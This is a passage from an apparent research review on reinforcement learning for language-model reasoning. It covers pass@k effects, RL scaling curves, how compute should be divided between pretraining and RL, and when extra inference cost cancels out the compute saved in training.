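Later work has reproduced the crossover. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to borderline problems, which the base model usually gets wrong but sometimes solves. Training can narrow the model's attempts at such a problem to one approach, and if that approach is wrong, the rare correct solutions disappear. The paper treats this loss as something better training methods could prevent.

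### Evidence that training can add abilities

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities by improving simple steps that the base model already performs some of the time. To see why this is plausible, suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 percent, the model solves the problem in about 12 percent of attempts, without having learned any new kind of step.

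The same example shows that the dispute is ambiguous about what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. The base model technically could solve this one, since its chance of success was above zero. But a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly have recorded the problem as unsolvable for the base model and counted the later success as a new ability.

Reinforcement learning on a problem achieves little when every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit and applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They ran this process for three rounds. Across five models, pass@256 (the share of problems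 solved at least once in 256 attempts) on three mathematics benchmarks rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

This is good evidence that training can raise the base model's limit, but the method used a teacher, so some of the gain may come from distillation despite the small number of examples. Longer training may also help without a teacher. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with much more reinforcement learning would eventually beat the base model at large k.

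### What changes inside a small model

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) looks for the answer inside the model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal signals into thousands of features, some of which respond to recognisable things such as a line break or an arithmetic sign. The researchers used the same set of features for the base model and every saved stage of its training, so they could follow each feature through training.

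In Du and colleagues' main experiment, on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, only about ten features changed much. The ones that grew stronger mostly responded to paragraph breaks, mathematical symbols and the starts of new steps. The team then added these features to the untrained model's signals, a technique called steering.

| | Correct answer in the required format | Correct answer in any format | Used the required format |
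|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The first column is the score that the training rewarded. Reinforcement learning raised it by 12.5 points but raised the score with any answer format accepted by only 3.3, so most of the measured improvement came from putting answers in a format the grader could read. The paper's summary says that steering recovers "around 80%" of the gain from reinforcement learning, although in this test the steered model scored slightly higher than the trained one. The samples were small enough that this difference could be chance.

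Longer training improved the reasoning. After 2,000 further updates, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. Du and colleagues also identified features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain, so steering can't reproduce everything training does.

Another test used a Qwen model specialised in mathematics and 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong in its default answer and the trained model got right. The base model solved 91 percent of them within 16 attempts and all within 64. These problems were easy, however, and a comparison with prompting suggests that difficulty matters. Showing the base model a few worked examples raised its GSM8K score from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, almost the same as the trained model's 76.0. On MATH-500, a harder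 benchmark, the examples raised its score from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, while the trained model reached 61.4.

The study shows that part of a reported reasoning gain may come from formatting. It is much weaker evidence about o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because their baselines, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already tuned to follow instructions and probably lost few points for misplaced answers. The tests that removed features also gave clear results only at 1.5 billion parameters, and were inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion.

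### Reliability as a saving

The compute-equivalent gain is based on ordinary benchmark scores, which measure how often a single answer is right, so better reliability raises the score just as a new ability does. Someone who asks a question once is much better off with a model that is right nine times in ten than with one that is right one time in ten. Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, reasoning training can replace a lot of pretraining for this user.

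But the saving would then apply only to problems that the base model can sometimes solve. If researchers calculated the gain from pass@256 instead of pass@1, the gain would be below 1 for many of the models in Yue and colleagues' experiments, because the trained model solves fewer problems than its base model. A developer who used reinforcement learning instead of a larger pretraining run would get a more reliable model, but would still need a better base model or a stronger teacher to solve problems that the current one can't. If reinforcement learning can add abilities, as Cai and colleagues' results suggest it can with some help, it can replace pretraining for harder problems too.

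Greater reliability also saves inference compute in one respect, because the model needs fewer attempts. On the 29 problems in Du and colleagues' test, the base model needed about 16 attempts to solve nine problems in ten, which the trained model did in one. The base model would also need a person or program to pick out the correct answer. Where a program can do this with little compute, as with code that has a good set of tests, a developer could get part of the benefit of reasoning training by sampling repeatedly from the base model. Most questions have no such check, so the trained model's advantage is much harder to replace.

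For small models with short training runs, the evidence suggests that training mainly makes the model more reliable. It is unclear how far this holds for the largest reasoning models, because outsiders can't sample hundreds of answers from base models that companies haven't released.

### An experiment that would separate the parts

Separating the effects of training and longer thinking would require testing a model before and after training with the same number of tokens, at several lengths. He, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Beyond Correctness*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 616 of its own correct solutions to problems it had first failed and then solved on another try. They then tested the original and fine-tuned models on similar problems with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The fine-tuned model solved 17.0, 28.3, 47.2 and 48.1 percent of them, respectively,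 while the original solved none at any limit. In a related test, the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 891 tokens and the original's 858, so longer answers can't explain much of the improvement.

The original model's score of zero is misleading because He and colleagues chose problems that it had failed. Almost any change to the model would make it solve some of them. Even a version fine-tuned on wrong solutions solved 29.2 percent in the related test. On a broader set of 735 problems, the original model scored 50.6 percent and the fine-tuned model 51.8 percent, because losses on problems the original had solved largely offset the gains on problems it had failed. The study also used fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so it illustrates the method but does not settle how much of the gain comes from training.

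A fuller experiment would begin with one pretrained model and apply reinforcement learning to a copy. Researchers would then test both on the same unselected problems at, say, 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. They would have to match the number of tokens each model used, because a limit alone can cut off one model's answers and leave the other's untouched. The base model would also need a way to make good use of its tokens, such as worked examples in the prompt or a majority vote among several attempts. The grader would need to accept a correct answer in any format.

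The gap between the two models at each length would be the gain from training, and the rise in the base model's score with length would be the gain from more tokens. If the gap widened with length, that would show how much training helps a model use a longer chain of thought. To express the gap as a saving in training compute, the researchers would also have to test more heavily pretrained base models at the same lengths. This would give a compute-equivalent gain for each answer length instead of one figure that combines them. Ord notes that people inside the leading companies could easily separate the two kinds of gain, since they have both the reasoning models and their base models.

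## What happens to the gain as reasoning training is scaled up

Ho and Berg's estimate of a tenfold gain applies to the first reasoning models, which probably used far less compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Developers have since increased reinforcement learning compute many times over. If the gain keeps growing with that compute, reasoning training can keep replacing pretraining. If returns fall quickly, the tenfold gain was mostly a one-time improvement that forecasters should not expect to recur every year.

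### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out how performance depends on the amount of reinforcement learning. Their main model had 8 billion parameters and practised on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, they measured its pass rate (the share of its answers that were correct) on 1,000 other problems from the same collection. The pass rate R after compute C followed an S-shaped curve:

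R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute increases. M is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. The table shows the share of the possible gain achieved at different amounts of compute.

| Compute | Share of gain if B = 1 | Share of gain if B = 2 |
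|---|---|---|
| M / 10 | 9% | 1% |
| M / 3 | 25% | 10% |
| M | 50% | 50% |
| 3 × M | 75% | 90% |
| 10 × M | 91% | 99% |

For the best recipe in one set of experiments, the steepness B was about 2. At that value, going from 10 to 90 percent of the possible gain takes nine times as much compute, and further compute adds little.

Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a long run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek used about 100,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, though on older chips and with a much larger model.

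The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so A is not a limit on reasoning training in general. The researchers increased compute by training the model repeatedly on the same problems, so some of the levelling off may come from a lack of new problems.

### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one part of the recipe at a time, starting from a version of GRPO. The most striking improvement came from fixing a rounding problem that made the chips generating solutions and the chips training the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A different loss function, which decides how much each token counts in an update, also raised it a lot.

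Other changes mostly made training faster. In one, the chips that generated solutions received new parameters after every update, even halfway through a solution. The ceiling stayed about the same, but the model reached it sooner because fewer chips stood idle. (The study measures compute in chip-hours, so it counts less idle time as a gain in efficiency. A count of FLOP would not.)

The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 chip-hours each. This time hardly anything moved the ceiling. Going back to the old loss function left the ceiling about the same and lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. Even removing the rounding fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though the fix helped again in a larger one. As with the retro Transformer, the value of a component depends on what it is combined with,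 so it makes little sense to sort individual changes into those that raise the ceiling and those that don't.

Longer solutions and larger batches reliably raised the ceiling. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, the model improved more slowly at first but ended higher. Researchers can therefore pick the wrong recipe from a small test unless they fit the whole curve and compare the predicted ceilings. A stronger starting model helped even more. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

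### Varying pretraining as well

Scout's result suggests that how much reinforcement learning helps depends on the pretraining before it. Testing this properly requires training many models from scratch and then applying different amounts of reinforcement learning to each, which is too expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead, because even tiny models can learn to play it reasonably well.

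They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles with a chain of thought made entirely of chess moves, in which the model lists several ways the game might continue before it chooses one. Finally, they trained the models with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if the model found every move of a puzzle's solution and 0 if it made any mistake.

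The researchers ran this last stage 36 times, using four model sizes from 20 to 680 million parameters and different amounts of pretraining. They then fitted one formula to all the runs:

Score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

The score is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the model solves on the first attempt, and C is the compute for reinforcement learning in FLOP. L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. The second term is zero when C is 10²⁰ FLOP, so f(L) is the predicted score there. The function g gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in C.

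Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning (rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99). Models pretrained on more text also improved faster with reinforcement learning. By the fitted formula, ten times as many pretraining tokens added about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The number of parameters had a smaller effect.

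The formula had a typical error of 1.9 points on runs that the researchers left out of the fit. When they left out all the runs of the largest model, the error on those runs rose to 4.8 points. The largest model is only about three times the size of the next one, so extending the formula to a frontier model would be very risky.

Most of the runs were too short to level off, but those of the 20-million-parameter model did. Their estimated ceiling ranged from 12 to 47 percent, depending on how well the researchers had pretrained the model. A developer who cuts pretraining and relies on reinforcement learning to compensate may therefore have a lower ceiling.

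### How much of the budget should go to reinforcement learning

Shen and colleagues looked for the division of compute that gave the best score at each total budget. At small budgets, the best division put nearly everything into pretraining, since a weak model rarely earns a reward in reinforcement learning. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent for the 20-million-parameter model. When the researchers used their formula to compare models of different sizes, the share rose from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to 28 percent at 680 million.

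These shares are much higher than the few percent that DeepSeek used for R1. If the chess results carry over to reasoning models, the first such models had far too little reinforcement learning for their size, and adding more was an easy way to improve them. The exact share matters less, because the predicted score hardly changes near the best division. The shares are measured in FLOP, but generating solutions uses chips inefficiently, so a developer who pays for chips by the hour would want a somewhat smaller share of reinforcement learning.

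When the models got 16 attempts at each puzzle, however, reinforcement learning helped the smallest one but did almost nothing for the larger ones, and sometimes made them slightly worse. More pretraining was often the better use of the compute. Yue and colleagues found much the same in language models.

### Easy and hard puzzles

To explain this, Shen and colleagues looked at how the probability of each possible move changed during reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's three most probable moves, and training made it more likely. On hard puzzles, training sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 percent into the top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves that were already probable, and this became more common as the puzzles got harder. This helps explain why a model can solve more puzzles on its first attempt without solving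 many more in 16 attempts.

In their chains of thought, the models also considered more alternatives at each point and chose better among them, but they did not look further ahead. They still had trouble with lines of more than five moves.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found a similar mixture of effects in language models. They trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. On most mathematics benchmarks, the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model. On BoxNet, a task at which the base model rarely succeeded, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 answers sampled from the base model for the same question. A larger sample might have included some of these strategies,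 so this is weak evidence that they were new.

### From chess to language models

Chess is easier to study than language because the models' vocabulary has only 81 tokens and a program can check every move exactly. Shen and colleagues report a mistake in their fine-tuning that left the models badly prepared for texts longer than those in pretraining. The mistake hurt the small models most, so it may have exaggerated the advantage of larger models.

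They therefore repeated part of the experiment with a language model of 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it mostly on mathematical text and saved 14 versions, the first after 10 billion tokens and the last after 200 billion. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The versions with more pretraining again scored higher and improved faster. This is encouraging, but all the versions had the same number of parameters, and they did not test for the best way to divide compute.

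Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested a much wider range of sizes. They applied GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The error rate, which is the share of wrong answers, fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log(error rate) = −k × log C + constant

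If k is 0.1, ten times more compute multiplies the error rate by 0.79, so an error rate of 50 percent falls to about 40 percent. Larger models had a higher k, which agrees with the chess result, but k rose only slightly beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because each update took less compute, so it could be updated more times. The researchers conclude that k approaches a limit. This is plausible, but their formula assumes a limit, and they tested only one Qwen size above 32 billion parameters. The formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

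Unlike the curve of Khatri and colleagues, this formula has no ceiling below a perfect score. The disagreement may not mean much, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight, so a short run fits several formulas about equally well. Cheng and colleagues tested two such formulas and found that how reliably they predicted later training depended on the training problems and on the subject of the test.

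Tan and colleagues also found that training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but barely improved them on programming or science questions, and that larger models got worse at a logic puzzle. A compute-equivalent gain measured on mathematics could therefore keep rising while the gain in other subjects stayed the same.

### Ord's exchange rate

Ord reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion from two graphs of o1's AIME scores that OpenAI published when it announced the model. The score rose from about 33 to 66 percent as OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute 100-fold, and from about 20 to 80 percent as the model used 100 times more compute to answer. Ord reads the first slope as half the second. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would then take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning compute.

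The figure of 10,000 is rounded up. At 33 points for every factor of 100, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times more compute. In the later chart for o3, the score rises from 26 to 88 percent as compute grows by a factor of 10,000, which implies about 7,400 times more compute for the same 60-point gain. The charts support Ord's general point, since all three figures are very large.

He also compares o1 with o3, which had about ten times more reinforcement learning. As his exchange rate predicts, o3 reached the same scores as o1 using a third as many tokens.

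Ord then uses two earlier estimates, one from board games, that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more pretraining would take a million times more reinforcement learning. By the same arithmetic, the tenfold gain that Ho and Berg estimated would take 1,000 times more reinforcement learning.

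Increasing reinforcement learning compute added little to total training compute only while it was tiny compared with pretraining compute. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested they were for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total 5.5-fold. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total. He expected perhaps one or two more large jumps beyond GPT-5 before further increases would add substantially to total training compute.

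However, his numbers do not imply that developers should stop there. Suppose that 1,000 times more reinforcement learning is always worth 10 times more pretraining. A 1 percent increase in reinforcement learning is then worth a third as much as a 1 percent increase in pretraining, so it makes sense to give it a third as much compute, or a quarter of the total. This is close to the 20 to 28 percent that Shen and colleagues found in chess, although the agreement could easily be chance. From that point, a developer would scale both stages together. Ten times more of each would be worth 10 × 10^(1/3), or about 22, times more pretraining alone, so reinforcement learning would still contribute, but only a factor of about 2.2 for every tenfold increase in total compute.

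### One bit per solution

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord suggests why reinforcement learning might scale so badly. He measures how much information the model receives in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. A well-trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token of pretraining gives it only about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, the single reward for a solution of 10,000 tokens provides at most 1 bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is a factor of about 3 million.

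Each result carries at most 1 bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, the average result carries only about 0.08 bits, because failure is already expected.

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit about whether a solution works may be worth more than many bits about the wording of an online comment. Graders can also give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or fail. He thinks the main effect may be on breadth, because pretraining teaches a model a little about nearly everything, while reinforcement learning may mostly improve performance on the tasks that developers choose. The weak transfer that Tan and colleagues measured is consistent with this.

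The argument explains why reinforcement learning needs so much compute better than it explains why the slope is so shallow. If reinforcement learning always needed 30,000 times more compute to learn the same amount, its curve on a logarithmic scale would start further to the right but rise just as steeply. For the curve to flatten, the information per FLOP has to fall during training. That can happen when solutions get longer, as R1-Zero's did. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more updates, which would halve the slope.

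### What could change the curve

Ord's evidence covers very few models. His slopes for reinforcement learning come from two OpenAI charts, both based on AIME. He also compares o3 with GPT-5, but OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, so his assumed tenfold increase is a guess. He infers that no other company scales notably better, because their models are about as good as OpenAI's. But companies with similar scores could have quite different slopes, since they also differ in how much compute they use.

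A slope measured on one recipe may not hold for the next. Khatri and colleagues raised their baseline's ceiling by 9 points by fixing a rounding problem, which suggests that recipes in 2025 were far from perfect. The gain also depends on how a developer divides compute within reinforcement learning. In small experiments in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026), rewards were highest with about 72 percent of the compute used for updates when a program checked the answers. When a second model graded the reasoning, the best share was about 44 percent, partly because the grading used compute.

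Better environments, meaning sets of tasks with a way to grade the model's attempts, may matter most. Tan and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model could practise each problem up to 25 times with no clear loss compared with using new problems, but overfitted at 100. Developers can therefore reuse a collection of problems many times, but probably not enough to sustain several more tenfold increases in compute. After that they need new tasks, and a new kind of task might also teach the model something that more practice on the old ones would not. None of these studies measures how much new kinds of task would help, and FLOP counts exclude the work of building tasks.

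The exchange rate also applies only to a model that has already learned to reason. An ordinary base model could probably make little use of 100 times more tokens.

### A step or a yearly rate

Forecasters often express algorithmic progress as a factor per year, which can make a single large innovation look like a continuing trend. If developers take two years to adopt an innovation that multiplies effective compute by 10, it appears as progress of √10, or about 3.2 times, a year for those two years and adds no further growth afterward.

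Suppose all other algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by 3 each year, and the tenfold gain arrives over the first two years, or about 3.2 times a year. Together they multiply efficiency by about 9.5 a year in that period. The table shows what happens if a forecaster assumes this rate will continue.

| Algorithmic gain since the start | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
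| Without reasoning | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| With a one-time tenfold gain | 90 | 270 | 810 |
| Forecast from the first two years | 90 | 850 | 8,100 |

The forecast is exactly right after two years and ten times too high after four.

More reinforcement learning can produce further gains, but mostly because it uses more compute. Discovering that a small amount of reinforcement learning greatly improves a model is algorithmic progress. Using ten times more of it the next year is growth in training compute, and a forecaster who also counts the result as better efficiency counts it twice. This mistake was easy to make with the early models, because reinforcement learning was too small a part of their total training compute to notice. Improvements to the training method, such as those in ScaleRL, are algorithmic progress and could continue for years, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of their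 rate.

### Did reasoning speed up progress after April 2024?

Reasoning models are an obvious explanation for the faster growth in capability that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024, and their figures allow a rough check. On their scale, ten times more training compute is worth 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units. Capability grew by 0.34 units a year on the faster trend, so a one-time gain equivalent to ten times more training compute would account for about 14 months of that growth, compared with the 16 months between the change and the release of GPT-5, one of the last models in their data.

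If the acceleration was real, the gain from reasoning is about the right size to explain most of the extra growth up to that point. But reasoning models arrived several months too late to have started the acceleration.

On Epoch AI's general capability index, reasoning models kept improving faster than other models after their initial jump. If the gain had been one-time, scores should have jumped and then risen at the old pace. The continued faster improvement could come from growing reinforcement learning budgets, better training recipes, better data or longer answers.

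The comparison with other models may also exaggerate the difference, because most recent models without reasoning were not built to set records. Their slow improvement is weak evidence of how fast frontier models would have improved without reasoning.

If the faster growth came mainly from scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low base, it should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget. If the faster growth continues well beyond that point, much of it must come from better recipes, new environments or something other than reasoning.

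## Paying at inference for what is saved in training

Training a reasoning model takes less compute than training a much larger ordinary one, but the reasoning model uses more compute per answer because its answers are long. After enough answers, it has used more compute in total than the larger model would have.

### What extra inference compute can replace

A model can use extra inference compute to write a longer chain of thought, make many attempts, or search. When it searches, it writes several possible next steps, scores them and continues only from the best.

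Researchers were trading training compute against inference compute before reasoning models existed. Jones did so with board games in 2021, and Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed the subject for Epoch AI in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023). Ord gives the rate used in the previous section, at which 1,000 times more inference compute matches 100 times more training compute, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* and attributes it to Jones and Epoch AI. At that rate, matching a tenfold increase in pretraining takes 10^1.5, or about 32, times more inference compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 20 to 60 times more tokens than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a range that includes 32, although part of its gain came from training.

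Extra inference compute can make up for less training only up to a point. Ord notes that with some combinations of model, method and benchmark, the score levels off below 80 percent however much inference compute the model uses. In experiments by He and colleagues, raising the token limit eventually stopped improving the accuracy of Qwen3-8B. They also gave the model up to four more attempts at problems it had got wrong, and it solved a further 4.4 to 9.3 percent of the problems in their mathematics collections. Half of these successes came on the first new attempt, and later attempts added less and less. They had turned off the model's reasoning mode, and a reasoning model might make better use of the extra compute.

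### Choosing model size and attempts together

In 2024, Snell and colleagues showed that a small language model with extra inference compute can beat a larger one. They took the models as given. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), Roberts, Cho and colleagues study how a developer should train a model for this kind of use. Overtraining means training a small model on far more text than would be best if only training compute mattered.

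The paper looks for the best combination of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts per question k within two budgets:

6 × N × D ≤ training budget

2 × N × k ≤ inference budget

The inference budget is the compute for one token of output, added up over all the attempts. If a developer halves the size of the model, the same budgets pay for twice as much training text and twice as many attempts. To find out whether this makes up for the smaller model, Roberts and colleagues add a term to Hoffmann's formula:

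Loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

E is the minimum loss, and the researchers fit the other constants to their data. Loss here measures how unlikely the model is to answer correctly at least once in k attempts, and the last term shrinks as k increases.

They also tried predicting pass@k directly, which requires knowing how much the problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Applying its average success rate of 50 percent to every problem would give a prediction of 97 percent after five attempts, but the true figure would still be 50 percent. The researchers therefore estimate a distribution of success rates instead of one average.

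They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. At the largest training budget, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the inference budget allowed about one attempt by a 901-million-parameter model or 27 attempts by a 37-million-parameter model. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the small model solved 49.9 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for the best model trained in the Chinchilla proportions. The training budget implies that the small model read about 3,100 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the usual Chinchilla ratio. Overtrained models did better than Chinchilla-proportioned models on all eight tasks.

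The result is less general than it sounds. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to identify the correct attempt. On three of the eight tasks, even the better model solved less than 2 percent of the problems. The forecasts for frontier models extend to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest amount of compute tested. Overtraining also makes models harder to fine-tune, which matters if they still need reasoning training. After fine-tuning on three of the tasks, the overtrained models still performed better, but the best degree of overtraining was somewhat lower.

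Developers already overtrain their smaller models. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 290 tokens per parameter, and Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 890. (The paper describes these figures as multiples of the recommended ratio, but they are tokens per parameter.) The paper's method can't be used to decide how to divide compute between training and inference, because it treats the two budgets as fixed. That division depends on how many questions people ask the model.

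### A break-even calculation

The compute rules from the first section are enough to estimate when extra inference compute cancels out the compute saved in training. The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe real models.

The base model has 100 billion parameters and took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Reasoning training adds 20 percent to that compute and lengthens the average answer from 500 to 7,500 tokens. Pretraining with ten times as much compute instead should give similar performance, if the tenfold estimate for reasoning is right. With the best split between model size and data, the resulting model would be about √10, or 3.2, times larger, and its answers would still average 500 tokens.

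| | Reasoning model | Larger ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 316 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Tokens per answer | 7,500 | 500 |
| Compute per answer (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The reasoning model saves 1.76 × 10²⁶ FLOP in training and uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ more per answer:

Break-even = 1.76 × 10²⁶ / 1.18 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 150 billion answers

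A product that gives a billion answers a day uses up the saving in training compute after about 150 days. At a million answers a day, this would take about 400 years, so the extra inference compute adds little to the total for small products.

The length of the chain makes a large difference:

| Average tokens per answer | Extra compute per answer (FLOP) | Days until break-even, at a billion answers a day |
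|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ | 31 |
| 15,000 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 66 |
| 7,500 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 150 |
| 3,750 | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 410 |
| 2,000 | 8.4 × 10¹³ | 2,100 |
| 1,580 | 0 | Never |

Halving the chain from 7,500 tokens more than doubles the time to break-even, because the larger model also uses compute at inference. Below about 1,580 tokens, the reasoning model uses less compute in both training and inference. The break-even depends on the average chain length, so a developer can also save compute by using the long chain only for hard questions. If one question in five gets 7,500 tokens and the rest get 500, the average is 1,900 and the saving lasts more than seven years. The larger model might still give better answers to the questions that get short chains.

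The size of the gain from reasoning matters about as much. If reasoning is worth 5 times more pretraining, the saving lasts 60 days, and if it is worth 30 times more, about 600 days. The amount of compute used for reasoning training matters much less. Even if that stage took as much compute as pretraining, the saving would last about 135 days.

So far the example leaves out the compute used to read the question. The larger model uses 3.2 times as much compute as the reasoning model on each token it reads. With a question of 2,000 tokens, such as a few pages of a document, the reasoning model's extra compute falls to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the saving lasts about 550 days. If the question is longer than roughly 2,700 tokens, the reasoning model uses less compute overall.

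A developer who expects heavy use can also overtrain a smaller reasoning model. Under Hoffmann's formula, a model with 50 billion parameters can match the base model's loss if it trains on 3.4 times as much text, which takes 1.7 times the pretraining compute. It then needs half as much compute per answer, so at a billion answers a day the savings offset the additional training compute in about 19 days. But the smaller model would need about 115 trillion tokens of good text, and it would have to gain as much from reasoning training as the larger one.

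### Why an operation costs more in use

The calculation counts all operations equally, but developers pay for chip time, and generating text uses chips as inefficiently at inference as it does in reinforcement learning. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm, a chip serving few users does one or two operations for each byte it fetches from memory, although it could do two or three hundred.

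Generating many answers together lets the chips use each read of the parameters for all of them, but it doesn't reduce reading from the cache, where the model stores information about the earlier tokens of a conversation. Each conversation has its own cache, and in the standard design the chips read all of it for every new token. An answer 15 times as long therefore requires about 15², or 225, times as much reading from the cache, ignoring the tokens in the question.

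Attention also requires some arithmetic that the rule of two operations per parameter omits. A standard model with 80 layers and 10,000 numbers per token in each layer has roughly 100 billion parameters. Generating a token in this model takes about 4 × 80 × 10,000, or 3.2 million, extra operations for each earlier token. This raises the compute for a 7,500-token answer by only about 6 percent, but after 62,500 tokens it doubles the compute for the next token. Newer designs often reduce this extra compute.

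Speed also affects the price. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) calculates how arithmetic, memory speed, communication between chips and delays limit how fast and how cheaply a provider can generate text. Generating more answers at once makes each token cheaper but slower to arrive. The slowdown matters more for reasoning models because their answers are longer. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds and a 7,500-token answer takes two and a half minutes, so users have more reason to pay for speed.

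If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed in training and 10 percent when generating text, each operation takes four times as much chip time in generation as in training. The break-even in the example then comes after about 37 days instead of 150. The savings on long questions are also proportionally smaller in money than in FLOP, because the larger model can read all the tokens of a question at once, almost as efficiently as it trains.

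The gap between training and inference can change. Wing says that it widens with each generation of chips, because arithmetic speed has grown at least 56-fold from Nvidia's A100 to its Rubin chips and memory speed only 11-fold. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the organisation's findings, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. That estimate uses an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, so it is better evidence about recent hardware than a comparison of peak speeds. It suggests that inference has lately been catching up.

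### Will the running cost last?

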